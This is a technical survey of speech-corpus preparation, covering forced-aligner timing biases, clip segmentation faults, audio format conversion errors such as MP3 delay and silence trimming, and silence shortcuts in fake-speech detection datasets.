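Scicom's own data shows how a biased aligner can affect training labels. The company used Meta's CTC model with the default settings of ctc-forced-aligner, the package that puts a star before every word. It used the alignments for its published Malaysian speech corpora, for checking speech synthesis data and for labelling the ends of speakers' turns.

Zolkepli examined 32.3 million words from these corpora. At least 99.95% of word boundaries had a gap, and the gap lasted at least a tenth of a second at 44 to 54% of boundaries. In ordinary speech, most words follow the previous one without a gap. When MFA aligned read speech, it left a gap at only 12 to 23% of boundaries.

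He then ran a voice activity detector, a program that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. It marked the midpoints of 85 to 92% of the apparent pauses as speech. Such detectors can miss very short silences, so a few of these pauses may be real, but the comparison with MFA also suggests that most are false.

The gaps arise because CTC places a word's characters inside the word instead of at its edges. With the typical delays that Zolkepli measured on TIMIT, two words spoken without a break would appear about 59 milliseconds apart, and a 300-millisecond word would be labelled as about 240 milliseconds long.

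Many speech synthesisers learn from such labels how long each word should last and where to pause. A synthesiser trained on the Malaysian labels would learn to make words too short and to put a gap after nearly every one. Because the audio in those gaps is speech, it would also learn to produce the end of a word where the label has silence. The result could be clipped or halting speech in which the real pauses at commas and full stops are hard to distinguish. Synthesisers that work out timing from whole sentences would avoid most of this, unless someone had cut the recordings at the labelled times.

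An end-of-turn detector decides when a person has finished speaking, so that a voice assistant can reply. Its training data needs examples of pauses in the middle of a turn and silence at the end. Most of the mid-turn pauses in the Malaysian labels contain speech. The same package stretches the last word over any silence that follows, so the end of a turn may have no labelled silence. A detector trained on these labels could learn that real silence never occurs mid-turn and interrupt people who stop to think, or it could learn to ignore silence.

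These effects are likely, but nobody has measured them. Zolkepli didn't compare a synthesiser or a detector trained on the faulty labels with one trained on good ones. Other developers also use Meta's model to label training data. *MOSS-Audio Technical Report* (2026) describes using it through TorchAudio to time the words in automatically transcribed recordings. In Zolkepli's test, TorchAudio's decoder started words a median of 40 milliseconds late and ended them 18 milliseconds early. The MOSS-Audio pipeline also groups words into sentences, and errors of this size matter less for sentence times.

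### Aligners trained on another aligner's output

An aligner trained on another aligner's output can also learn its errors. To build Qwen3-ForcedAligner, Mu, Shi and colleagues (*LLM-ForcedAligner*, 2026) used MFA to label 56,000 hours of speech in ten languages. They rounded each start and end time to a multiple of 80 milliseconds and trained a speech model to predict these rounded times for each word. The speech synthesis project *SwanVoice* (2026) used MFA in the same way on 80,000 hours of Chinese and English speech.

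Mu and colleagues acknowledge that MFA's labels contain noise and systematic shifts, but say their model smooths these out. This is plausible for random errors. If MFA places some "b" sounds 30 milliseconds early and others 30 milliseconds late, and nothing in the audio predicts which, the new model does best by placing them in the middle. But if MFA places every "b" early, the new model learns to place them early too.

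The published results don't settle whether the smoothing works. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its aligner's average error as 42.9 milliseconds on test sets labelled by MFA, compared with 129.8 for NeMo's aligner and 133.2 for WhisperX. But an aligner scores better on these test sets when it agrees with MFA, even where MFA is wrong. On Chinese speech with human labels, the error was 27.8 milliseconds, against 88.6 for NeMo, but that comparison doesn't include MFA.

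Qwen3-ForcedAligner was less precise than MFA, the aligner it learned from, in the two English tests that include both. Zolkepli measured errors of 30.1 milliseconds for Qwen3-ForcedAligner and 19.1 for MFA on TIMIT, and Chu and colleagues measured 32.2 and 21.8. The 80-millisecond steps alone could account for much of this difference. Even an aligner that always chose the nearest step would be off by 20 milliseconds on average, with only half of its boundaries within 20 milliseconds. However, Qwen3-ForcedAligner needs no pronunciation dictionary, covers 11 languages with one model and works on long recordings. On five-minute Chinese recordings, its error was 24.8 milliseconds, compared with 140.0 for NeMo.

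FuseAlign gives better evidence of how far a model inherits errors from its training labels, because Vaidya and colleagues tested it alongside Gentle, the aligner that produced those labels. On AlignBench, Gentle placed a boundary more than 300 milliseconds off in 2.11% of words. FuseAlign did so in 0.68% of words when trained on Gentle's uncorrected labels, and in 0.38% when the team corrected the labels during training. So the model avoided most of Gentle's large errors even without the corrections.

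Small errors seem to carry over more than large ones. On Buckeye, 51.3% of words had a boundary more than 25 milliseconds off with FuseAlign, compared with 52.8% with Gentle and 44.6% with MFA. This would make sense if Gentle's large errors are mostly random and its small ones systematic, although FuseAlign's design could also limit its precision.

Zolkepli avoided the problem by training only on boundaries marked by people, but he had to check that people had marked them. Older aligners place boundaries at multiples of 10 milliseconds, which people do only by chance. In the Buckeye recordings he used for training, 6% of word boundaries fall on such multiples. The figure is 89% in part of L2-ARCTIC, a corpus of English spoken by non-native speakers, so he left that part out, although the documentation describes it as aligned by hand.

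## Cutting long recordings into training clips

Aligners work best when the text matches the recording from start to finish, which is rare for long recordings. An audiobook chapter opens with an announcement that isn't in the book, and a parliamentary record leaves out interruptions. Developers therefore first match parts of the text to parts of the audio. They use the stretches that match well as anchors, align the text and audio between them, cut the audio at pauses and discard the pieces that still match badly. A misplaced boundary matters more when cutting clips than in an aligner benchmark, because it can move a word into the wrong clip.

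### The LibriSpeech procedure

LibriSpeech's recordings come from the audiobook project LibriVox. Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Librispeech*, describe how they chose the recordings, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Flawed Data*, set out how the LibriSpeech team cut them up:

1. Match each audiobook to its text on Project Gutenberg, and leave out dramatic readings, which usually have several readers.
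2. Split each chapter's audio into pieces of at most 30 minutes and transcribe them with a recogniser trained on another corpus, VoxForge.
3. Search the chapter's text for the region closest to the recogniser's output, and take the audio that belongs to it.
4. Cut that audio at silences into clips shorter than 35 seconds.
5. Run a recogniser on each clip again, this time allowing only the clip's own words, with stray sounds between them or in place of a word. Discard the clip if the result differs too much from the text.
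6. Flag chapters that seem to have more than one speaker, and have a person check them.

The third step uses the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to find similar stretches in two long molecules. It fills in a table of scores, with the recogniser's words along one side and the book's words along the other:

H(i, j) = max[ 0, H(i − 1, j − 1) + m, H(i − 1, j) − 1, H(i, j − 1) − 1 ]

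In this example, m is 2 if recogniser word i and book word j are the same and −1 if they differ. Skipping a word on either side subtracts 1 from the score. The recogniser outputs "this is a librivox recording call me ish mail some years ago", and the book has "call me ishmael some years ago never mind how long". The score stays at 0 during the announcement, reaches 4 after "call me", drops to 2 after "ish mail" and ends at 8 on "ago". The program goes back from the highest score to the last zero, so the match runs from "call" to "ago" and excludes the announcement. The clip's transcript has the book's "ishmael" instead of the recogniser's "ish mail".

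A match is less reliable at its edges than in its middle. If the recogniser had written "all me ish mail", the score would fall back to 0 on "mail" and the match would start at "some", so one misheard sound would drop the book's first three words. If the reader didn't pause before "some", a cut at the nearest silence would leave those words in the clip's audio but not in its text.

*PromptTTSD* (2026), which matches spoken dialogue to whole books, has an extra stage for this problem. It first places long quotations and uses them as anchors, so the search for shorter ones covers less text. It then uses the surrounding words to recover any words missing from the ends of a match.

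Corpora for speech synthesis often have stricter rules. *LibriTTS* (2019), built from the same audiobooks as LibriSpeech, accepts a sentence as aligned only if every word matches the recogniser's output. The Persian audiobook corpus *ParsVoice* (2025) also checks whether each clip ends at the end of a sentence, because readers pause mid-sentence too.

### Subtitles and debates

Subtitles come with timings, but these are meant for viewers, and Galvez and colleagues found them too imprecise for The People's Speech. They divided a recogniser's output into chunks of about 15 seconds and searched the subtitles for each chunk's text. Some subtitles were translations, descriptions of the picture or the speaker's notes. When a subtitle file had nothing in common with the audio, the matching program ran for hours, so the team set a limit of 200 seconds. About 10% of the data exceeded this limit.

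*The Development of the Cambridge University Alignment Systems* describes a way to make the matching easier for television. The recogniser's language model is biased towards the words in that week's programmes, and the recogniser transcribes only the audio between the first and last captions, because the opening and closing of a programme often have no captions.

How much audio is kept depends largely on how closely the text follows the speech. Gao and colleagues count 1,300 of 4,900 hours kept in Europarl-ASR, a corpus of European Parliament debates, and 452 of 540 hours in the third version of TED-LIUM.

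### Four boundary faults

Suppose a clip should contain the ten words "the council will vote on the new bridge next tuesday", and the speaker continues with "after lunch we will hear from the engineer in charge". The table gives the error rates when the clip boundary is wrong and a perfect recogniser writes down exactly what is in the clip. CER counts spaces as characters.

| Fault | Audio | Reference | Errors | WER | CER |
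|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word cut in half | ends at "tues" | all ten words | 1 substitution | 1/10 = 10% | 6% |
| Text from the next clip | all ten words | ten words plus "after lunch" | 2 deletions | 2/12 = 17% | 19% |
| Speech with no text | all ten words | lacks "the council" | 2 insertions | 2/8 = 25% | 30% |
| Silence labelled as speech | ten words and 1.1 seconds of silence | all ten words | none | 0% | 0% |

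A bad cut usually damages two clips. The clip after the halved word begins with "day", which isn't in its text. If "after lunch" ends up in the first clip's text, it is missing from the second's, and the second clip has a WER of 25%.

Many of these clips would pass a filter. VoxPopuli's limit of 20% CER would let through the halved word and the borrowed text, and the 50% limit in The People's Speech would let through all four clips. GigaSpeech's limit of 4% WER would remove the first three.

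No filter based on words can detect the silence. At 15 characters a second, the sentence lasts about 3.5 seconds. With 0.3 seconds of padding at each end and a half-second pause in the middle, 24% of the clip is silence. The silence matters little to a speech recogniser, but it gives wrong labels to a model that learns to detect when people are speaking.

These faults also occur in data that people have reviewed. *TID System for Speech-COSER Challenge 2026* (2026) describes a supplied set of 14,487 short clips with human-reviewed transcripts. Most transcripts matched the audio, but some text belonged to a neighbouring clip, some transcripts were partial, and some clip boundaries had drifted. The team scored each clip by how well its text fitted the sound, listened to clips at different scores to choose a cut-off, and discarded 23.6% of the clips. Some of the discarded clips were probably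 fine, because overlapping speakers and long clips also lower the score.

### Cutting at fixed lengths

Gao and colleagues cut the LibriVox chapters behind LibriSpeech into clips without matching the text to the audio. They removed the non-speech audio, then divided the rest into 60-second clips and the text into the same number of equal pieces. Readers don't keep a constant pace, so the text doesn't line up exactly with the audio. In a chapter aligned by hand, the errors were largest for clips in the middle, which makes sense because the text and audio start and end together.

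A CTC model trained on 100 hours of these pieces had a word error rate of 98.8% on LibriSpeech's clean test set, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on LibriSpeech's own clips of the same recordings. With 960 hours, the rates were 99.6% and 3.3%, so more data didn't help the model trained on these pieces.

The team then used a modified version of CTC in which wildcards can replace doubtful words or match speech that has no text. This lowered the WER to 7.9% with 100 hours and 6.1% with 960 hours. The method failed with 15- or 30-second pieces. A five-second drift affects a third of a 15-second piece but only a twelfth of a 60-second one.

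The People's Speech has a milder form of the problem. Its chunks follow the recogniser's word times, so the cuts should fall between words. But Biswas, Boumadane and colleagues (2023), in *An efficient approach for the automated segmentation and transcription*, report that its uniform 15-second clips often break off speech abruptly, which leaves wrong text at the edges. They went back to 973 of the original recordings, averaging 55 minutes each, and rebuilt the clips:

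- A recogniser transcribed each recording, and a second program added punctuation so that they could divide the text into sentences.
- An aligner found each sentence in the audio, and another recogniser transcribed it again.
- They cut the result into clips of at most 15 seconds and 200 characters, with at least 0.2 seconds of pause between clips. Where there was over a second of silence, they kept 0.8 seconds of it.

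This gave 543 hours in about 204,000 clips. Finally, they looked for transcripts that matched the audio poorly and tried to replace them with the output of another recogniser.

To measure the effect, they trained the same pretrained model on three versions of the data: 538 hours of the original clips, the 543 rebuilt hours, and the 539 hours left after the last step. They then repeated all three runs with 624 hours of Common Voice added. The test sets were Common Voice, LibriSpeech, company earnings calls and mock medical consultations. The table shows how much average WER, weighted by the number of words in each test set, fell relative to training on the original clips.

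| Training data | Rebuilt clips | Rebuilt clips, transcripts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The People's Speech only | 17% | 19.7% (3.2 points) |
| With Common Voice | 6.9% | 11.1% (1.6 points) |

The 19.7% reflects new transcripts as well as better cutting. Biswas and colleagues replaced the old transcripts, many of which came from unreliable subtitles, with the output of strong speech recognisers. They didn't train a model on the new cuts with the old text, or on the old cuts with the new text, so the share due to cutting is unknown. The benefit shrank by almost half once Common Voice made up more than half of the training data.

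### Checking both ends of a clip

The National Library of Sweden used a more targeted check when it retrained Whisper on Swedish (Vesterbacka, Rekathati and colleagues, 2025, *Swedish Whispers*). Its data came mainly from television subtitles, YouTube and recordings of the Swedish parliament. Swedish subtitles condense speech to give viewers time to read, so a whole-clip comparison can't easily distinguish condensed text from misplaced text.

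The team used timestamps to join subtitle blocks or aligned sentences into chunks of up to 30 seconds. Two recognisers, Whisper and a Swedish model called VoxRex, transcribed each chunk, partly to guard against text that Whisper invents. The team compared the transcript with the recogniser's output, both in full and over just the first ten and last ten characters. They trained Whisper on a chunk's timestamps only if the character error rate (CER) at the ends was 0.2 or less, or about two wrong characters in ten.

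In the example above, the reference with borrowed text ends in "fter lunch" and the recogniser's output ends in "xt tuesday". These endings barely match, although the CER for the whole clip is only 19%. A subtitle that condenses the middle of a sentence can still pass.

In the first round of training, chunks that failed this check still counted, but without timestamps. The second round required all chunks to pass it, along with stricter tests of the whole text, and the corpus shrank from 56,514 hours to 8,533:

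| Source | First round (hours) | Second round (hours) | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles from the public broadcaster SVT | 18,468 | 688 | 4% |
| Subtitles from other television recordings | 8,629 | 421 | 5% |
| YouTube subtitles | 7,164 | 2,001 | 28% |
| Parliament | 21,949 | 5,119 | 23% |

The largest retrained model had a WER of 5.4% on the Swedish part of FLEURS, compared with 7.8% for the original Whisper. The team didn't train a version without the check, so it isn't clear how much the check contributed. They also warn that a filter based on Whisper may reject dialects that Whisper transcribes poorly.

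### Speech labels that include silence

Corpora for speech recognition often include silence on purpose. Annotators pad the start and end of each segment to avoid clipping a word, and keep a sentence whole even if the speaker pauses. This silence causes problems when developers reuse the segments for speaker diarization, the task of working out who speaks when. Horiguchi, Tawara and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Really Repurpose Multi-Speaker ASR Corpus for Speaker Diarization?*, found that models learn how loose each corpus's boundaries are and do poorly on recordings from elsewhere. *ClusterVAD* (2026) argues that voice activity detectors (VADs) also learn the convention used in their labels, and that conventions differ. For example, the diarization benchmark DIHARD splits a speaker's segment at any pause of 0.2 seconds or more.

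A follow-up, *Tight Boundary Prediction in Speaker Diarization Using Causal—Anticausal Consistency* (Horiguchi, Delcroix and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect by comparing a model trained on the original labels with one trained on tight labels from forced alignment. The training data was 354 hours long, most of it from meeting corpora with loose labels. Diarization error is the sum of missed speech, silence marked as speech, and speech given to the wrong person. On the mixed headset recordings of AMI, the error was 34.9% with the original labels and 14.8% with the tight ones. The tight labels also served as the reference there, which favours the model trained on them. But the error also fell from 29.9% to 26.1% on DIHARD III, which has hand-made tight labels and wasn't in the training data.

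Forced alignment of this kind needs a separate microphone for each speaker, which web recordings don't have. The team's alternative uses two models, one with access only to past audio and the other only to future audio. The first can't start a segment before the speech begins, because there is no speech to detect yet, and the second can't extend a segment past the end of the speech. Where the average of their predictions falls below 50%, the method relabels the audio as silence. Training on the new labels gave about 70% of the improvement from tight labels. The most aggressive tightening isn't always best, since one version with a lower diarization error led to more missing words when a recogniser used its segments.

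### What thresholds and clip lengths leave out

A VAD estimates the probability that each moment of a recording contains speech, and marks it as speech if the probability is above a threshold. *IndicFDB* (Roy, Banga et al., 2026) ran Silero, a popular detector, on 1,000 hours of conversation in Indian languages with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.7. Both settings marked the same 285,383 stretches as speech, and the lower one marked another 25,971, or 9.1% more. These extra stretches included both non-speech noises and quiet or noisy speech, so the lower threshold would add clips of noise to a corpus, while the higher one would leave out some real speech.

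Processing a recording before cutting it can make a speech detector miss quiet speech, as a higher detection threshold can. In *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (2026), a noise-removal program made soft background voices so faint that the speech detector Silero, at a threshold of 0.55, missed about 360 of 7,607 utterances.

Length limits remove other kinds of speech. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes splitting AMI turns longer than 15 seconds at the midpoint of a pause between two words and discarding anything under 3 seconds, which would include most one-word answers. The other three corpora in that project have no word times, so their long turns had to be left out. *WhisperAlign* (2026) kept only clips of 20 to 28 seconds from 113 hour-long Bengali recordings. About 34 hours remained after a manual check for cut-off words and wrong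 text. A model trained only on such clips gets no examples of short recordings.

GigaSpeech's released clips average 4.4 seconds, according to *Accurate, fast, cheap* (2025), so a model trained on them gets little context from earlier sentences and few long pauses.

### Joining the clips again

Drexler Fox, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Updated Corpora and Benchmarks for Long-Form Speech Recognition*, tried to rejoin the clips in three English corpora so that researchers could train and test on long recordings. For GigaSpeech, they joined clips with consecutive numbers. This raised the average length only from 4 to 11.8 seconds in the 1,000-hour set, which is a random sample with few neighbouring clips, so they also built a 200-hour set from the longest unbroken runs, which average 295 seconds.

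TED-LIUM was harder because its transcripts lack some words that are in the audio. The team used fuller transcripts from the TED website and joined two clips only if no text was missing between them.

VoxPopuli's CER filter had excluded 57% of the transcribed clips from the training, development and test sets. The team listened to several, judged that they sounded about as good as the rest, and put them back wherever they filled a gap. The training set grew from 536 to 1,112 hours.

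They then trained transducers on the original clips alone and with the long versions added:

| Test set | WER on short clips, trained on clips | WER on long recordings, trained on clips | WER on long recordings, long data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED-LIUM | 5.86% | 6.08% | 5.71% |
| GigaSpeech | 13.98% | 17.06% | 16.36% |
| VoxPopuli | 8.29% | 19.33% | 29.84% |

Encoder-decoder models trained on clips did much worse on long recordings, mainly because they left out words. Adding long examples to the training data greatly reduced those omissions.

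On VoxPopuli, the added data made the transducer much worse. Drexler Fox and colleagues think they were too permissive in restoring clips, because some of the restored transcripts were heavily edited, even with words in a different order, and didn't match the speech even when the audio was clear. Restored clips also increased the long test set from 5 to 18 hours, so some of the errors in the last row probably come from the reference transcripts.

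## Errors from converting audio to a standard format

Clips from different sources rarely share a format, so developers convert them to one sampling rate, file format, loudness and length. This step, called audio standardisation, changes the audio but not the transcript. It can remove part of the speech or shift it so that it no longer matches the word timestamps. In a corpus for classifying recordings, for example as real or fake voices, it can also leave a trace that reveals the class.

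### Resampling

A tone above half the sampling rate produces the same samples as a slower one, so a file can't carry it. At 8,000 samples a second, a 5 kHz tone goes through five eighths of a cycle between samples and a 3 kHz tone through three eighths. At every sample n, the two have the same value:

cos(2π × 5n/8) = cos(2π × 3n/8)

If a program converted 16 kHz audio to 8 kHz by keeping every second sample, the sound between 4 and 8 kHz would reappear as false sound below 4 kHz. Good resampling software therefore filters out everything above 4 kHz first.

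Upsampling telephone audio from 8 to 16 kHz fills in new samples between the old ones but adds no frequencies above the original 4 kHz limit. The file's header then gives a rate of 16 kHz, so its listed format is the same as that of a true 16 kHz recording. A typical recogniser receives 80 energy values for each frame, and about 19 of them describe bands above 4 kHz. In an upsampled file, those 19 stay near their minimum.

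Hissing consonants lose the most. An "s" has most of its energy above 4 kHz, which is why "s" and "f" are easy to confuse on the telephone. Women and children tend to produce a higher "s" than men, so their speech loses more of it. Telephone lines also cut off sound below about 300 Hz, which includes the basic pitch of most adult voices.

*Bandwidth Embeddings for Mixed-bandwidth Speech Recognition* (2019) compares four ways to train a recogniser when some of the speech is at 16 kHz and some at 8 kHz:

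| Training data | WER on 16 kHz speech | WER on 8 kHz speech |
|---|---|---|
| 16 kHz speech only | 13.1% | 23.8% |
| 8 kHz speech only | 22.4% | 21.0% |
| Both, each at its own rate | 13.6% | 26.2% |
| Both, with 8 kHz speech upsampled | 13.4% | 20.9% |

Pooling 8 kHz and 16 kHz speech without resampling gave the worst result on 8 kHz speech, probably because the same input value represented different frequencies in different files. Upsampling the 8 kHz speech fixed this and made results on 16 kHz speech only 0.3 points worse. Upsampling is therefore the right choice for a recogniser, even though it leaves an empty frequency band.

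### Lossy compression

MP3, AAC and Opus make files smaller by discarding detail that people are unlikely to hear. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) notes that the developers of LAME, a widely used MP3 encoder, tuned it with listening tests. A speech model may need detail that a listener does not. The losses are large at low bit rates. *Efficient Audio Enhancement with a Differentiable Psychoacoustic Loss* (2026), a paper on music, reports that MP3 at 32 kilobits a second removes everything above 5.5 kHz and leaves holes in the remaining spectrum.

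Teke (2026), in *ufakzeka-kulak*, measured how much such losses matter to a small Turkish recogniser trained on 4,977 hours of speech. He scored it on the original test recordings and on degraded copies of them. The table gives the rise in WER in percentage points:

| Copy | FLEURS (read) | Common Voice (read) | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, 6 kilobits a second | 5.17 | 7.52 | 8.03 |
| Opus, 12 kilobits a second | 0.43 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
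| Telephone band, 8 kHz | 3.73 | 4.91 | 3.77 |
| 20 dB quieter | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 30 dB quieter | 2.05 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The strongest compression raised the WER by four fifths from 9.16% on the original Common Voice recordings. Doubling the bit rate removed most of that increase. GigaSpeech stores its audio as Opus at 32 kilobits a second, so its compression probably raises a recogniser's WER very little.

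Newer codecs are neural networks that learn from recordings which details of the audio to keep. Most of those recordings are Western English, as *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech* (2026) points out, so the codecs may blur sounds and accents that were rare in their training data.

### Why MP3 moves every word

An MP3 encoder works on blocks of samples and puts padding before the first one. In LAME's source code, Taylor (2000), in *encoder.h*, sets the encoder's delay at 576 samples and gives the decoder's as 528 + 1. At 8 kHz, the speech in the decoded file therefore comes late by

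(576 + 529) / 8,000 = 0.138125 seconds, or 138.125 milliseconds.

Zolkepli converted 1,344 TIMIT sentences to 8 kHz MP3 and back, and measured a delay of exactly 138.125 milliseconds in each. FFmpeg, the conversion program he used, doesn't trim the padding that causes this delay when the sampling rate is 8 kHz. The padding is a fixed number of samples, so it lasts 69 milliseconds at 16 kHz and 25 at 44.1 kHz.

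Suppose a speaker says "three" from 2.000 to 2.300 seconds in the original recording, and the word runs from 2.138 to 2.438 seconds in the decoded MP3. If a developer aligns the original and applies the times to the MP3 copy, every label is 138 milliseconds early. The first 46% of the audio labelled "three" comes before the word starts, and the last 46% of the word falls outside the label. If the developer aligns the MP3 and trains on the original, every label is late by the same amount, and a clip cut at the label starts almost halfway through the word. For comparison, the least precise aligner in Zolkepli's TIMIT test was off by 77.5 milliseconds on average.

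A speech recogniser that trains on whole clips with whole transcripts is hardly affected, because the clip just gains a little silence at the start. The shift matters for models that learn from timestamps, such as speech synthesisers, end-of-turn detectors and diarization models. Call centres often archive calls as low-rate MP3, so Zolkepli expects the error in any labels made on such an archive and then applied to another copy of the audio.

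The size of the shift also depends on the software. A comment in Taylor's code gives 1,160 samples as the setting that matches Fraunhofer's encoder, which would bring the total at 8 kHz to 211 milliseconds. LAME's *A Good Example For Tuning Pre-Echo Detection Criterion* lists 528 samples for encoders based on the standard's own model. AAC files usually start with 2,112 samples of padding, or 264 milliseconds at 8 kHz. Apple's 2009 technical note *AAC Audio* explains that common AAC formats had no satisfactory way to record the padding's length, so playback software assumed 2,112 samples.

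The delay is easy to remove if both copies exist. Zolkepli slid one copy along the other until the waveforms matched best, then trimmed the offset, and no delay remained in any file. Of the other telephone formats he tested, only Opus added a delay, of an eighth of a millisecond. A project that aligns and trains on the same decoded files avoids the problem.

### Loudness

There are two common ways to even out loudness. Peak normalisation divides every sample by the largest one in the file. RMS normalisation (root mean square, a kind of average) scales the file to a set average level. With peak normalisation, a single cough can determine how loud the speech ends up. If the speech peaks at 0.1 and the cough at 0.5, the speech will peak at 0.2 after normalisation. Without the cough it would peak at 1.0, five times the amplitude.

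Neither method removes noise, because each raises the noise together with the speech. Recognisers can handle differences in level if their training data includes them. Teke changed the level of half of his training clips by random amounts between -40 and +6 dB. (A drop of 20 dB divides the amplitude by ten.) In a pilot run, this lowered the WER on quiet copies by 1.7 points and left it unchanged at the original level.

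Loudness can also be part of what a model should learn. Parkinson's disease and other conditions that affect speech muscles can change how loudly people speak, and normalising loudness removes that symptom from the recordings along with differences between microphones.

### Silence trimming and padding

Trimming programs usually compare each frame with the loudest frame in the file. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming*, first trimmed sound from the start and end of each clip if it was more than 40 dB below the loudest frame (less than 1% of its amplitude). They then tried stricter thresholds of 20 dB (10%) and 15 dB (18%), which they warn may remove quiet speech.

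Silence trimming cuts the weakest consonants first. A "th" can be more than 20 dB quieter than a stressed vowel, so trimming may turn an opening "think" into "ink" while the transcript stays the same. Soft speakers lose more speech if the clip also contains a loud noise, because the noise raises the trimming threshold.

Removing pauses inside a clip can also remove part of a "p", "t" or "k", because these sounds begin with a short silence. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) describes a test set without pauses, made for a competition in detecting fake speech. The organisers counted any gap under 50 milliseconds between words as speech, which kept these consonants and nasal sounds in the audio.

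Some developers pad short clips with zeros so that all clips have the same length. Elabid and Arar found that this changes how WavLM, a pretrained speech model, represents the speech itself. The model's first layer rescales its values by their average over the whole input, including the zeros. In the fourth layer, padding changed the values by 31% on average for untrimmed clips and 44% for trimmed ones. Marking the zeros so that later layers ignore them reduced the change but didn't remove it.

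### Denoising

Speech recognisers often do worse on recordings after noise reduction, even though the recordings are more pleasant to listen to. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) added three kinds of noise, at three levels each, to 500 mock medical consultations. They cleaned the original and noisy versions with the neural denoiser MetricGAN+, then tested four recognisers on the audio before and after cleaning. Denoising raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and noise condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. With heavy background noise, Whisper's error rate rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. Even without added noise, denoising raised error rates by 1.3 to 3.2 points.

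Other denoisers do less damage. *DENOASR* (Rai, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) compared several on a mixture of lectures, parliamentary speeches, TED talks and read sentences. MetricGAN+ again did badly, raising the WER of Whisper's base model from 9.6 to 13.3% and that of a recogniser from NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit from 12.2 to 14.4%. It also widened the gap between men's and women's median WER from 2.7 to 3.9 points for the NeMo model.

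The best method in their comparison was another neural denoiser, DEMUCS, followed by a filter that removes everything below 300 Hz. It narrowed the gap between men and women for both recognisers. The WER fell slightly for NeMo, to 12.0%, but rose for Whisper, to 10.3%. Both teams cleaned only the test audio, so the results don't show the effect of using the same denoiser on the training data.

### Mixing channels

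Most programs convert stereo to a single channel by averaging the left and right channels. If a telephone recording has one speaker on each channel, averaging halves the amplitude of both voices and mixes them wherever the speakers talk at once. Keeping only one channel avoids this but removes a speaker, whose words may still be in the transcript.

Averaging two microphones in the same room can cancel part of a voice. If the sound travels 17 centimetres further to one microphone, it arrives there half a millisecond later. That delay is half a cycle at 1 kHz, so the two signals cancel out, and the same happens at 3, 5 and 7 kHz. The loss depends on where the person sits, and the voice of someone equally far from both microphones is unaffected.

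### Silence that marks real speech

When a classifier chooses between a few labels and the recordings for one label went through different equipment or software, the model can score well by detecting that difference. This is less of a problem for speech recognition, because the format of a file seldom predicts the words spoken in it.

ASVspoof, a series of competitions in detecting fake speech, is the best-known example. Its 2019 dataset combines genuine studio recordings with output from speech synthesis and voice conversion systems. The genuine clips usually have longer silences at the start and end. Developers of speech synthesisers tend to trim silence from their training data, so the synthetic voices start speaking immediately.

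Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, trained a small neural network to detect fake speech using only the length of the silence before the speech in each clip. It had an equal error rate (EER) of 15.1% on the test set. The EER is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes a detector accepts equals the share of genuine clips it rejects, and guessing gives 50%.

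They then trained three larger networks on the sound itself, using whole clips in one version, random 2.4-second slices in another, and clips with the silence trimmed at 40 dB in a third. The random slices often missed the ends of the clips.

| Network | EER, whole clips | EER, random slices | EER, trimmed clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 24.7% | 27.2% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 20.0% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 19.1% | 27.3% |

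Without reliable access to the silence, all three did worse than the network given only its length. Trimming only the test clips raised the EER of an LSTM trained on whole clips from 7.4% to 35.3%.

The length of the silence explains only part of this increase. Müller and colleagues point out that real silence contains faint room and microphone noise, which synthesisers copy poorly, so trimming also removes valid evidence that a recording is real. The trimmed CNN still had an EER of 0.7% on the development set, whose fakes come from the same systems as the training data. It failed on fakes from new systems, which the untrimmed CNN had apparently used the silence to help detect.

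### Attempts to fix the silence problem

The organisers of the 2021 competition added a hidden test set without pauses. *ASVspoof 2021* reports separate tests of one official baseline detector, using an error score that is 0 for a perfect detector and 1 for a useless one. Removing pauses between words raised the score from 0.426 to 0.471, while trimming the two ends raised it to 0.908.

*ASVspoof 5* (2024) describes how the organisers replaced the studio recordings with crowdsourced speech for the fifth edition. In the new training set, a delay before the speech is still a clue to whether a clip is genuine. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) reports that most of the training clips start with speech, and that those with a delay are either genuine or come from two of the fake-speech systems. The development set doesn't have this pattern.

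In FakeAVCeleb, a deepfake video dataset, the fake audio starts with a few milliseconds of silence that the real audio lacks, according to *DeepFake Doctor* (2025). A detector that learned from ASVspoof that silence indicates genuine speech would be misled by this. File size can also reveal whether a video is fake. *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026) finds a strong association between a video's label and its size relative to its length in the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge. Differences in compression could produce this pattern.

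Newer pretrained models haven't removed the problem. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) altered pauses, frequencies and loudness in the ASVspoof test sets, and changing the pauses affected their detector the most. Elabid and Arar trained a small classifier on each of WavLM's 12 layers. Trimming only the test clips, at 40 dB, raised the EER by 6.3 to 19.9 points at every layer.

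They also tested the classifiers on In-the-Wild, a set of real and fake recordings of public figures. Training on trimmed audio lowered the error at three of the layers, whether or not they trimmed the test clips. At three others, trimming the test clips helped only the classifiers trained on trimmed audio. So trimming the training data can help on recordings from other sources, though not at every layer.

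Trimming can also introduce a new difference between genuine and fake clips. Elabid and Arar left a clip untouched if trimming would leave less than half a second. At 15 dB, this applied to 4.7% of the genuine clips in In-the-Wild and 1.8% of the fake ones. Detection also remains difficult after trimming, as *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) finds that detectors retrained without silence still struggle with fakes that contain no silence.

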